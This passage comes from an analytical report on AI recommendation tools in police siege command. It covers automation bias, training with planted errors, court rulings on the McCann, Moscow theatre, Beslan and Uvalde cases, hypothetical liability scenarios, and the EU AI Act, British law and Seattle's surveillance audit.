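The commander's response also depends on what the program recommends. Waiting is usually the default in a siege, so a recommendation to wait would often match what the commander already believed. Selten and colleagues' findings suggest that this agreement would make the advice more persuasive, though it wouldn't make it more likely to be right. A danger score that changes every few minutes gives the commander another excuse to delay, since the next update might always settle the question.

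All this is inference, because the research on inertia studied commanders who were not using recommendation tools, and the tools were tested on people who were not commanding sieges. An experiment could study both together by giving trained commanders the same simulated siege, providing half of them with a recommendation, and measuring what they decided and when.

A simpler remedy would be to have software track the decision without recommending an answer. *Decision inertia* suggests setting clear strategic goals, and artificial deadlines where no real ones exist, according to a summary by Tidsskrift for Norsk psykologforening (2015), the Norwegian psychologists' journal. A shared list of open demands, of the kind the police lacked in Sydney, could also show the time by which an officer had agreed to answer each one. The evidence that deadlines help is suggestive at best. Alison and colleagues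 observed that inertia was associated with the lack of a deadline, but did not show that adding one cures it. They also cite earlier research in which time pressure made people readier to choose but not always more accurate.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Explaining a program's recommendations might help officers spot its mistakes, but the results so far are disappointing. In the Dutch experiment, the explanation for choosing the motorway was that robbers often flee that way, which the officers already believed. This explanation made no measurable difference to their trust, and the experiment could not test whether it improved their choices.

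*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in text, pictures or both on retired police officers and members of the public using a predictive policing system, which forecasts crime. Explanations that combined text and pictures made the retired officers trust the system more but did not lead to better decisions. None of the formats helped people trust it to the right degree. In a siege, such an explanation could be worse than none, because a commander would feel surer of a decision that was no better.

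Explanations that give an officer something specific to check might do better. An officer who reads "this score rests on a 2009 conviction and no current report of a weapon" knows what to question, unlike one who reads "suspects often flee by motorway". This is a reason to test such explanations on commanders, but it does not show that they would work.

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 criminal investigators at one British agency about a tool to help them analyse large amounts of sometimes distressing material. The investigators wanted summaries of the reasons for the tool's conclusions, and some thought a confidence score would help them trust it. One preferred a tool that showed when its results were uncertain. The investigators expected people to check the results and wanted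 to be able to decide without the tool.

These requests are sensible, but the tool was still in development, so they do not show how the investigators would behave with it. One participant said he would prefer a slower, more accurate tool, but an investigator with a large backlog can make that choice more easily than a commander with ten seconds to decide.

A confidence figure also helps only if it is accurate. To check a program's "80%" rating, police would have to collect many cases with that rating and count how many turned out as predicted. Even 100 cases would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. At the rate Seattle's negotiators handled hostage and barricade incidents in the 1990s, collecting 100 cases would take about four years, even if every incident received an 80% rating. For a program that transcribes speech or recognises vehicles, police could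 collect the cases in days, so they could test its confidence figures far more thoroughly.

### Deciding first, and hearing the case against

Another proposal is for the commander to record a provisional decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. This would stop the recommendation from shaping her first view, and would show investigators later whether it had changed her mind. It might also make confirmation bias worse, because she may want to defend the choice she has just written down. None of the experiments above compared deciding first with seeing the advice first, so they don't show whether this happens.

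The procedure would suit a deliberate action better than an emergency one. A strategic commander with an hour to consider an entry plan has two minutes to write down her view and what would change it, but a forward commander responding to a gunshot does not.

A program could also generate objections to whatever the commander proposes. This might have been useful in Sydney, where the coroner criticised commanders for not challenging the advice they received. But Selten and colleagues found that officers trust contrary advice less, and Power and Alison found that disagreement from a trusted source increases self-doubt. So the commander might dismiss the program's objections, or take them so seriously that she goes back to deliberating. The risk of further deliberation would be greatest for a commander who already struggles to decide, because the program could object to any plan at any time.

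The objection would be more useful if it were limited to one checkable fact. For example, "Nobody has come out since 5 p.m., and the case for waiting assumes that talks are working" gives the commander a reason to ask the negotiators whether talks are working. A long list of what might go wrong with an entry mostly repeats what she is already worried about.

### Practising with wrong advice

To teach commanders when a tool fails, instructors have to deliberately include wrong recommendations in exercises, because ordinary exercises may not contain any. If a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a commander sees 20 of them in training, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so most commanders would finish the course without seeing the tool make a mistake.

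Planting errors in every exercise would teach commanders to reject good advice as well. The distinction by Wickens and colleagues suggests a better pattern, in which the tool works properly for several sessions and then fails without warning. In some exercises it should give wrong advice, and in others it should fail to report something important, such as a second gunman on a camera it is supposed to monitor.

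There is little evidence that training with planted errors would work. Rovira and Parasuraman found that controllers felt more confident about managing without the software when it had been imperfect than when it had been reliable, which might help someone overrule a bad recommendation. But those controllers had also performed worse with the imperfect software, so their confidence did not show skill. Power recommends training commanders to anticipate choices between bad options, though she says this still needs testing with the emergency services. Planted errors could be part of that training.

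Police could do some of the testing during exercises, using the method from Copenhagen. The tool would run in every exercise but show its advice to only half of the commanders, chosen at random. The instructors would know which recommendations were wrong because they wrote the scenario. They could then measure how often commanders rejected wrong recommendations, how often they rejected good ones, and how much longer they took to decide when they saw the advice.

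## Who answers when a siege decision goes wrong

In an exercise, the instructors know which recommendations were wrong because they wrote them. After a real siege, someone has to find out which were wrong, and several bodies may try. They can examine the same events and hear the same witnesses but still disagree about whether anyone is to blame, because each has a different question to answer.

### What each forum can find and impose

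The details vary between countries, but the work divides roughly like this:

| Forum | What it decides | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Inquest or public inquiry | How people died and what went wrong | Published findings and recommendations, but no punishment or damages |
| Criminal trial | Whether a named person or organisation committed an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or a fine |
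| Civil claim | Whether someone owes the claimant compensation, usually on a lower standard of proof | Damages |
| Disciplinary hearing | Whether an officer broke the force's own standards | A warning, demotion or dismissal |
| Political dismissal | Whether a chief still has the confidence of those who can remove them | Loss of the post |
| Human-rights court | Whether the state met its duties | A ruling against the state and compensation, but no sentence on anyone |

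An inquest often produces the fullest account, since a coroner doesn't have to fit the facts to a charge. The Lindt Café coroner could describe a failed handover in detail without deciding whether it was a crime. A civil claim can name more defendants than a prosecution usually does. The Kenwood students are suing the maker of the gun detector along with the officials and officers who acted on its alarm, and the court will have to divide any blame among them.

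Political dismissal is the least precise of these forums. Politicians can dismiss a chief within days because they need no evidence that the chief caused the mistake, and the dismissal may leave the cause uncorrected.

The forums also depend on each other for evidence. Relatives of people who died in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege lost their compensation claims in the Russian courts. The European Court of Human Rights later attributed this mainly to the lack of a thorough criminal investigation, which left the families with little evidence to support their case.

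### Gibraltar: guesses passed on as facts

In Europe, the duty to run an armed operation carefully comes largely from a case about a shooting rather than a siege. On 6 March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, who were planning to bomb the territory. The soldiers' superiors had told them that a parked car held a bomb, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. But the three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car held no bomb. The police later found the group's explosives in Spain.

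In 1995, in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had breached Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. An inquest jury had earlier heard 79 witnesses over 19 days and decided by nine votes to two that the killings were lawful. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined such cases before the court did, had found no breach by eleven votes to six.

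The court did not blame the soldiers. It held that a state can justify force that rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, even if the belief turns out to be mistaken. The soldiers had such a belief because of what their superiors had told them.

But the court also asked whether the authorities had planned and controlled the operation so as to "minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force". It found that they had not, partly because they had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had also not allowed enough for other explanations, such as a reconnaissance trip, even though they did not expect the attack until two days later. The soldiers were also trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, which made mistakes in the briefing far more dangerous.

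The court was particularly troubled by how one report had changed as officers passed it on. A soldier known as G looked briefly at the outside of the car, noticed that its aerial seemed out of place, and reported a "suspect car bomb". He was not an expert in explosives or radio communications, and the court thought his report meant only that he could not rule out a bomb. The soldiers who fired said they had understood that there definitely was one.

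Nine judges dissented. They thought the soldiers would have had to act the same way even if they had been told only that the car was suspect, because of what a bomb could have done. They also warned against hindsight. In their view, a decision is culpably mistaken only if the authorities should have preferred another course given what they knew at the time.

A display in a command centre can also drop the "unconfirmed" label from a report, although neither side in this argument was talking about software. On the majority's reasoning, the officers who approved such a display would share responsibility for what the entry team did next, and the state could not rely only on the team's honest belief.

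The court awarded the families no damages, because the three had intended to plant a bomb. The only consequences for the government were the ruling itself and an order to pay £38,700 towards the families' legal costs, less the legal aid they had received.

### The Moscow theatre: the rescue after the assault

In October 2002, armed separatists took several hundred people hostage in a Moscow theatre and wired the main hall with explosives. On the third day, Russian special forces pumped in a gas to knock everyone out, then stormed the building. According to The Moscow Times, 130 hostages died in the theatre or later in hospital, including ten children.

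In *Finogenov and Others v Russia* (2011), the court judged some parts of the operation more strictly than others. It gave the authorities considerable latitude over the decisions to storm the building and use gas, because they were short of time, did not control the inside of the building, and had good reason to fear that an explosion would kill all the hostages. It found no breach in either decision.

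The court examined the rescue more strictly. The authorities had about two days to prepare it, they controlled the streets outside, and they had expected mass casualties from the start. They should also have had a general emergency plan.

The plan they used assumed bullet and blast wounds, so the hospitals called in mainly surgeons, although the gas made toxicologists essential. Most of the medics learned about the gas only when they saw the victims. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, which put them at risk of choking. Nobody seems to have marked those who had received an antidote injection, so some may have had two and others had none. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while the hospital 20 metres from the theatre took far fewer than planned.

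The court accepted that the security service might have kept the gas secret before the assault in case the plan leaked, but saw no reason to keep it secret afterwards. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas was released, and nobody used that time to warn the medics or change the plan. The court ruled that the rescue breached Article 2.

A court that applied this division to software would probably be lenient about how a commander used a risk score in the seconds after a shot. It would have less reason to be lenient about choices the police made months before, such as whether to test the score or make sure an urgent message could reach the ambulance crews.

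The court found a separate breach in Russia's investigation. Investigators had opened the case under the laws on terrorism and hostage-taking, neither of which covers negligence by officials. They questioned hardly any members of the crisis team and never learned the formula of the gas. The investigating team included officers of the security service that had planned the operation.

The authorities had destroyed all of the crisis team's working papers, and the government did not explain when, why or on whose orders. As a result, the court said, nobody knows when the decision to use the gas was made or how long officials had to consider its side effects.

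### Beslan: a headquarters without a clear commander

On 1 September 2004, gunmen seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and held more than 1,000 people, many of them children. Two days later there were explosions in the gymnasium. Hostages tried to flee, the gunmen fired on them, and Russian forces attacked. More than 330 people died.

*Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017) is the court's most detailed account of how a siege command can fail. Under Russian law an operational headquarters was in charge, but the authorities did not formally settle its leadership and membership until about 30 hours into the siege. Even then its membership was unclear, with some documents listing 13 members and others seven. Five supposed members later testified that they had not attended its meetings, had not known how many hostages there were or what the gunmen wanted, and had not discussed an assault.

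The European Court of Human Rights linked this confusion to failures in preparing the rescue services. The official number of hostages was about a third of the real one, and the headquarters did not give the fire or health services the true figure. One health official learned it privately on the second evening and only then arranged for enough doctors and supplies. Nobody had told the fire service to keep engines near the school, despite the obvious risk of fire from the gunmen's bombs. For two and a half days, the headquarters gave the rescue services no plan.

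It also kept no records of its meetings or decisions. The court said this gave the appearance of "a void of formal responsibility", which later proceedings in Russia could not fill. More than a decade after the siege it was still unclear who had made the most important decisions, or when.

According to the court, one of the first tasks in such a crisis is to set out clearly who is responsible for what and who must tell whom. The team in charge should gather and share information, choose how to negotiate, and work out what may happen, including an assault. The court accepted that some disorder is unavoidable and did not second-guess political choices such as the general strategy. *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*, in Irish Legal News, reports that the court held by five votes to two that Russia had breached Article 2 in how it planned and controlled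 the operation. The court also unanimously found the investigation inadequate.

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, the court accepted that the decision to use force was justified once the killing had begun. But it found a breach in how Russian forces carried out that decision, because they fired a tank cannon, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at a building that held hostages. Russian law had given those who took part in such operations almost complete immunity for any harm they caused and had set no clear limits on their choice of weapons.

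The court ordered Russia to pay €2.955 million in damages and €88,000 in legal costs, as The Irish Times' *Russia failed to prevent Beslan school massacre, court rules* reported. The relatives of each person who died shared up to €10,000. The Russian government called the ruling unacceptable. The court said its task was to judge the state as a whole, not to establish the liability of individuals. In Russia, prosecutors had brought two cases against police officers in the region, one of which ended in an amnesty and the other in acquittals.

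A modern command centre would record much more than the Beslan headquarters did, but even a log with many entries may contain little about commanders' reasons, as the Lindt Café inquest found.

### Stockwell and the officers who fired

A ruling against a state may leave the officers who fired with no penalty. In 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a terrorist, at Stockwell Underground station. The two judges who dissented in the Beslan case noted that nobody had prosecuted the officers, and that the court in the human-rights case that followed the shooting had accepted that they honestly believed he was a terrorist.

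The dissenters thought this showed a double standard, since the majority now expected Russian forces to check that a room held no hostages before firing heavy weapons into it. The comparison seems weak, because an officer who believes the man in front of him is about to set off a bomb has a second or two to decide, whereas a commander usually has longer to consider what a tank shell will do to a building full of children.

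### Uvalde: prosecuting individual officers

Prosecutors in Texas have charged individual officers. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde. About 77 minutes passed before federal agents stormed the classroom and killed him, according to WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court*. Of the nearly 400 officers who responded, only two have faced criminal charges, both from the school district's police.

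One was Adrian Gonzales, whom prosecutors accused of failing to confront the gunman in the first minutes. He faced 29 counts of abandoning or endangering a child, for the 19 children who died and ten who survived. FOX 7 Austin's *Uvalde school shooting* reports that his lawyers called him a scapegoat for a system-wide failure and argued that he had radioed for help, assisted with evacuations and done the best he could with the information he had. Education Week (2026) reports that they also told the jury a conviction would require officers to be "perfect" and would lead many to hold back for fear of prosecution.

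The jury acquitted the former Uvalde officer on every count in January 2026. It had deliberated for more than seven hours, and he had faced up to two years in prison, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Former Uvalde officer acquitted in trial over police response to Robb Elementary*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that this was the second such acquittal. In 2023 a jury cleared Scot Peterson, a sheriff's deputy, over the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which 17 people died.

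The other defendant is Pete Arredondo, then chief of the school district's police. He faces ten counts and has pleaded not guilty. A judge has moved his trial to Corpus Christi because an impartial jury would be hard to find in Uvalde, and it should begin on 22 February 2027, according to *Pete Arredondo's trial moved to Nueces County, set for February 2027*.

Prosecutors say Arredondo ignored his training by waiting. He says he followed it and did not consider himself the incident commander, although investigators concluded that he was. As at Beslan, people still argue years later about who was in charge. Somebody at Uvalde could have prevented much of this argument by announcing over the radio who had command and having a dispatcher log it.

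Arredondo's lawyers raised another difficulty with prosecuting an officer for doing too little. They said the indictment described children the gunman had already put in danger, without explaining what Arredondo himself had done to endanger them. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, so a jury may have to decide the point.

The court may also have to manage without important witnesses. Arredondo wants 19 federal border agents to testify. WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief in court to compel federal agents' testimony* quotes a filing in which his lawyer says their evidence would help to show "whether he alone is responsible for the delay". The district attorney wants three of the agents to cooperate too. Their agency has refused both requests, saying that cooperation would take agents off duty and might reveal confidential techniques, and both sides have sued.

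Two acquittals are too few to show how juries will treat commanders, and neither man was in charge of the whole response. But they suggest that it is hard to persuade a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that one officer should go to prison for a failure many others shared. A recommendation tool would give the defence something else to blame.

### If the commander follows wrong advice

None of these cases involved a program that advised the commander, and there is no known ruling on one in a siege. An invented siege can show where the principles lead. A man with a pistol is holding three colleagues in a warehouse office. The city council bought the police a tool that estimates risk, a company built it, and the police force set it up and trained its officers. (In many places the force is also the buyer.)

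At 6 p.m. the tool gives a 12% chance that the man will hurt someone in the next three hours, and recommends more talking. The commander agrees and postpones a planned entry. At 7.30 the man shoots a hostage.

The shooting does not prove the rating was wrong. If the tool's 12% ratings are accurate, about one captor in eight with that rating will hurt someone. Investigators would have to examine how the tool reached the figure. Suppose they find that it missed the man's conviction for a shooting because a clerk had misspelt his name, and that it would otherwise have shown 55%.

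*McCann* concerned a decision to shoot, but its test of an honest belief held for good reasons is a sensible way to judge the commander here. She had good reasons if the screen showed "no violent history found" and nothing contradicted it, but not if a detective had told her about the conviction at 5.30 and she relied on the figure on the screen instead.

The force would have to explain why it let a name search affect a danger rating without telling commanders how often such searches fail. The council should have asked whether anyone had tested the tool on sieges. If the company knew about the problem with misspelt names and said nothing, it would bear much of the blame, but if its manual clearly warned of the problem, some of that blame would shift back to the force.

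The contract may decide whether the council or the company ultimately pays any damages. It would probably not protect the state in a human-rights court, which would ask whether the operation as a whole took proper care of the hostages' lives.

### If the commander rejects right advice

Suppose instead that at 6 p.m. the tool recommends approving the entry, because nobody has come out and the man's demands have not changed for five hours. The commander refuses because a negotiator has just told her that the man is asking what a lawyer would cost, and she takes this as a sign that he is considering surrender. At 7.30 p.m. he shoots a hostage.

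Under the test that the dissenting judges proposed over Gibraltar, the officer would be judged by what she should have preferred, given what she knew at 6 p.m. That is fairer than judging her by the newspaper coverage, which would say that an officer ignored a computer's recommendation to send the police in. She had a specific reason for her decision that was not available to the tool. If she wrote it down, an inquest could judge it. Her position would be much worse if she had dismissed the recommendation without reading it.

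How investigators treat this case will affect what other commanders do. Let p be the chance, in a commander's own judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose that following wrong advice brings her one unit of blame, because she can share it with the tool, and that overruling right advice brings her five. If she cares only about protecting herself, she will overrule the tool when:

p > 5 × (1 − p)

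This is true only when p is above five-sixths, or about 83%, so she would follow advice that she thought had an 80% chance of being wrong. The numbers are invented, and most commanders care far more about the hostages than this example assumes. But Power and Alison found in interviews that fear of later blame sometimes delayed decisions, and such fear could also push commanders towards following the recommendation on the screen.

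The force can reduce that pressure by giving decisions to follow the tool the same scrutiny as decisions to overrule it. The force may also bear some responsibility for the commander's rejection of the tool's advice. If the tool recommended an entry in each of the last six exercises, whatever the scenario, the commander had learned to ignore it, and either the company built it badly or the force chose a poor setting. The council should have asked how often the tool recommended an entry when none was needed.

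The company's product gave the right advice, so the company will want to show that the advice was also clear. Investigators should therefore look at what the commander saw on the screen, not at a report the company prepares afterwards.

### If the software drops a warning

In a third version of the siege, a hostage secretly texts her sister at 6.50 p.m. to say that the man is loading his gun and has picked someone. The sister forwards the text to the police, five minutes after sending them a different message. The software treats messages from the same number within ten minutes as duplicates, so it hides the new one and the commander never sees it.

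Devitt (2022), writing about military teams that use artificial intelligence, argues that a person left uninformed by others is not morally to blame unless their own actions kept the information from them. On that view, the commander is largely blameless. She would not be if she had switched off message alerts because they annoyed her, or had known about the fault for a month and done nothing.

Whoever chose the ten-minute rule would bear most of the responsibility. If it was the company's fixed setting, the company should have foreseen that frightened people send several messages in a row. If a police technician chose it to reduce clutter, the force is responsible for that choice and for not assigning someone to check the hidden messages. The buyer's mistake would be accepting a product that could hide a message without showing that it had.

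This fault is also the easiest to miss afterwards. A reviewer reading the decision log would see that the commander acted sensibly on everything she saw, and the sister might be the only person who knew that a message was missing. If the software kept no list of what it hid, the company could not establish whether its software had hidden the message.

A missing record can count against the authorities. In the Moscow case the court said that when only the authorities know all or most of the facts, the burden of explaining a death may shift to the government, and a court may draw strong inferences if the government withholds crucial documents. The same reasoning might apply if the only record was on a supplier's server and the supplier had wiped it.

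### Whether software leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers fear that nobody will be responsible in cases like these. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people cede so much control to learning machines that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machines do. The machine can't be blamed either, because it does not understand right and wrong.

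Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that having a human in the loop, a common answer to the problem of accountability, "is no safeguard against failure". They imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy because drones have identified it as military, when the vehicles are full of refugees. The pilot made the final decision but could hardly check the information behind it. Walker-Munro and Assaad think liability should depend on how the human and the machine worked together in each case. That principle is reasonable, but it would make liability hard to predict.

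Devitt worries that the nearest person, an operator with little real control over the system, will take the blame anyway, while those who built, bought and maintained it escape blame. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She expects society to punish operators because people want somebody to answer.

The two worries are related. Even if no one person deserves all the blame, an angry public may still pick someone, and a commander whose name is beside "approved" in the log is an obvious choice. This could happen to the commander at the invented siege above the bakery, who had ten seconds and a screen showing the entry plan.

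At least for siege software, the idea of a responsibility gap faces two good objections. Matthias was concerned with machines that people cannot sufficiently control, but a commander with an hour to consider a recommendation can question or refuse it. And even where she has no real control, other people had earlier set the alarm threshold, decided that no tests on sieges were needed, and put the product on sale.

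It also helps to say which kind of responsibility is missing. Devitt sets out five kinds, from a declaration on responsible artificial intelligence: what caused the harm, who is morally answerable, who is legally liable, whose job it was to do something, and how trustworthy a person or organisation is. In the siege with the hidden text, the software was part of the cause, the technician had the job of choosing the rule, and the city might be liable. The commander may not be morally to blame at all, but there is still someone to answer for what happened.

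Organisations, as well as people, can be held accountable. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few bad soldiers even when rules, training and procedures had made the deaths likely. Crawford would therefore hold the army itself morally responsible. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. This objection matters little if the aim is to pay compensation or change a procedure, but it matters more to a family who want to hear a person admit a mistake.

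The court cases give mixed support to the fear of crumple zones. In the Gibraltar case, the court cleared the soldiers who fired and faulted those who had planned the operation and briefed them. In Texas, the jury acquitted Gonzales over a failure that hundreds of officers shared. But he waited more than a year and a half for that verdict after his indictment, and most of the people who shaped the response that day have never had to defend it in criminal court.

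Beslan is the strongest evidence that a responsibility gap can arise without a machine. Officials created one there by leaving the membership of their headquarters vague and writing nothing down. Software could widen such a gap by adding people whose choices matter but who are nowhere near the siege. A force could narrow it beforehand by keeping a short list of who approved each tool, chose its settings, tested it and may switch it off. The list would have to name individuals, because a team cannot be called as a witness.

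## What the rules require before and during use

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require police forces that use a high-risk program to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. British law instead regulates automated decisions about people, whatever software produced them. In the United States, most of the rules come from states and cities.

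### Which siege tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act classifies software mainly by its intended purpose. Under Article 6, a program is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes emergency dispatch and several kinds of police work. The list does not mention sieges, so the table shows how it is likely to apply to them.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Provision |
|---|---|---|
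| Ranks emergency calls or chooses which units to send | High-risk | Annex III, point 5(d) |
| Estimates whether a person will commit a crime | High-risk, or banned if it relies only on profiling or personality traits | Annex III, point 6(d); Article 5(1)(d) |
| Infers a captor's emotions from his voice | High-risk | Annex III, point 1(c) |
| Identifies faces at a distance | High-risk, and mostly banned for live police use in public places | Annex III, point 1(a); Article 5(1)(h) |
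| Transcribes or translates calls, or searches old reports | Usually not high-risk | Article 6(3) |
| Detects guns in camera images | Probably not high-risk, unless its alarms also send or rank units | Not named in Annex III |

The ban on crime prediction would probably not apply to a danger score for a hostage-taker. The Act lets software support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and holding people at gunpoint is such a fact. A program like Fresno's, which rated whoever lived at an address, would be harder to defend.

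Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The Act's preamble gives speech processing, translation and file searches as examples. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people. The company that makes the tool decides whether the exemption applies and must record its reasons.

This exemption is lenient for transcription software, because one missing word in a transcript can influence a commander more than a danger score would. Under the Act, the exemption depends on the purpose the maker intended, even though the danger comes from how the commander uses the text.

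### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to software that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most command-centre software would fall under the earlier date.

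*Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards, and the bodies that assess products against them, were not ready for the original date of 2 August 2026. The amendment also softened Article 4, which covers staff training. Police and suppliers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A force could meet that duty by running a course, even if commanders still trusted the tool too much afterwards.

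Police may have even longer to make old dispatch systems comply. Article 111, as adopted in 2024, gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to do this for existing high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no change to that date.

### What suppliers and police will have to do

The supplier has most of the duties. It must manage risks (Article 9), use data suited to the tool's intended location and setting (Article 10), make the tool log events automatically (Article 12) and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). For dispatch and crime-risk tools, the supplier can check its own compliance without an outside assessor.

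Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a tool be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the police must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the tool and suspend its use if it seems to create a serious risk. Article 27 requires them to assess the tool's effect on people's rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool, and what they will do if something goes wrong. For a tool used in a siege, the people considered should include the hostages and neighbours as well as the captor.

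The logging rules require less than an inquest would need. Police must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The coroner published his findings on the Lindt Café about 29 months after the siege, and Pete Arredondo's trial should begin almost five years after the Uvalde shooting. Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote face recognition and similar systems, so a dispatch tool's log could meet the rules without showing what the dispatcher saw on the screen.

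Article 46 allows police to put a high-risk tool into service before anyone has assessed it if someone faces a specific and imminent threat to life. The police must ask for authorisation during or soon after its use. A commander could therefore use an unproven tool for the first time during a siege, when mistakes would do the most harm.

### Live face recognition

The Act's restrictions on live face recognition already apply. Police may use it in public places to search for particular victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes, including hostage-taking. But each member state must first pass a law permitting such use, and police may use it only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for.

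A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the search beforehand. In an urgent case, police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The Bakersfield siege lasted 15 or 16 hours, so under these rules it could have ended before police had to request approval.

If the judge refuses permission, police must stop and delete the results. This protects passers-by whose faces the cameras scanned. But an inquest may later examine why a commander believed a certain man was inside, and the match that persuaded her may no longer exist. Police should agree with their lawyers in advance how the decision log will record that a commander relied on a match.

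The rules on live identification don't cover a search using a still from a recording. From December 2027, Article 26 will generally require police to seek authorisation for such a search within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts about the crime. Detectives who thought they recognised a gunman on television, as some did in Sydney, could probably use that exception.

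### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

British police follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they use personal data for law enforcement. Part 3 used to forbid them to make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with sections 50A to 50D, which came into force in February 2026. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone.

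For other significant decisions, police can rely on software alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Under section 50A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can further define what counts through regulations.

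These safeguards would suit a decision to take away someone's firearms licence, but a person barricaded inside a building can hardly contest a decision to force entry. The law lets police omit the safeguards to protect public security or other people's rights, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. If police have already forced entry by then, reconsidering the decision does not help the people inside.

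The British rule also covers only part of what software does during a siege. It would apply to a danger score that led directly to action against a named man, but it would hardly apply to a program that planned a cordon and left an alley open, because that decision was not about any particular person.

National police guidance is broader but less exact. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant on AI in which forces undertake to use it lawfully and openly, be able to explain it, and remain accountable for it. The covenant sets out principles but doesn't specify how much checking a commander must do.

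The courts have been firmer about checks before use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that the police still had to check for bias themselves.

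### The Seattle audit

American cities often control police technology through their councils. Seattle's Surveillance Ordinance requires the council to review and approve new surveillance technology before the city acquires it, according to a City of Seattle document. The council has reviewed the police dispatch system under it. New York's POST Act requires publication instead of approval, so the public can read the police department's policies on drones and the Domain Awareness System.

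Police can start using a system that a council has approved before they have finished writing the rules for it. Seattle's real-time crime centre opened in 2025, but an audit in November 2026 found that the police were still drafting procedures for its day-to-day work, as South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026) reported. The Policing Project at New York University carried out the audit for Mayor Katie Wilson and made 19 recommendations.

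The auditors took no position on whether the centre should continue (KIRO 7, *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center*, 2026). They also did not examine cybersecurity (Sundberg, *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, 2026).

The centre gives police live access to more than 500 cameras, and most of its work supports officers responding to 911 calls. Barnett (2026), in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*, describes several protections that rested on habit or promises. The police normally deleted unneeded footage after five days, but could have kept it for 30 without changing any policy. Their supplier, Axon, had informally agreed to leave new surveillance features off by default. Official policy limited the centre to "serious and violent" crimes, but the police took this to include all kinds of misdemeanours.

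Actual use of the cameras may have been better than the paperwork. The city's inspector general reviewed 1,659 saved clips and found that about 98% concerned serious or violent crimes or high-priority incidents, according to *Audit of CCTV cameras Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson turned off* in The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. But two other city reviews, one also by the inspector general, found problems, including traffic cameras streaming to the centre without authorisation (Sundberg, 2026, *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*).

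For anyone investigating a siege, the most important gap is in the records of AI searches. The audit called for the police to fix the problem of unlogged AI searches, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Yet the City of Seattle's *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)* states that the centre's systems log all activity. Both may be true if the system recorded that an analyst opened a camera but not what the analyst searched for. In one test, the police searched for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt, and the software returned an image of a pigeon. If a commander acted on a result like that, an investigator would need to see the search as well as the image.

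The auditors also wanted staff to give a case number or a reason each time they opened a camera. In a siege, staff could enter one case number at the start and attach every later search to it.

### Warrants, live operations and the city's reply

The most contested recommendation was that police should get a warrant before they use several cameras to trace someone's past movements. The requirement would not apply in an emergency, for example if police needed to prevent physical harm or a suspect's escape. Analysts could follow a gunman from camera to camera as he ran towards a building. Once the siege was over, detectives would need a warrant to trace where he had been all week.

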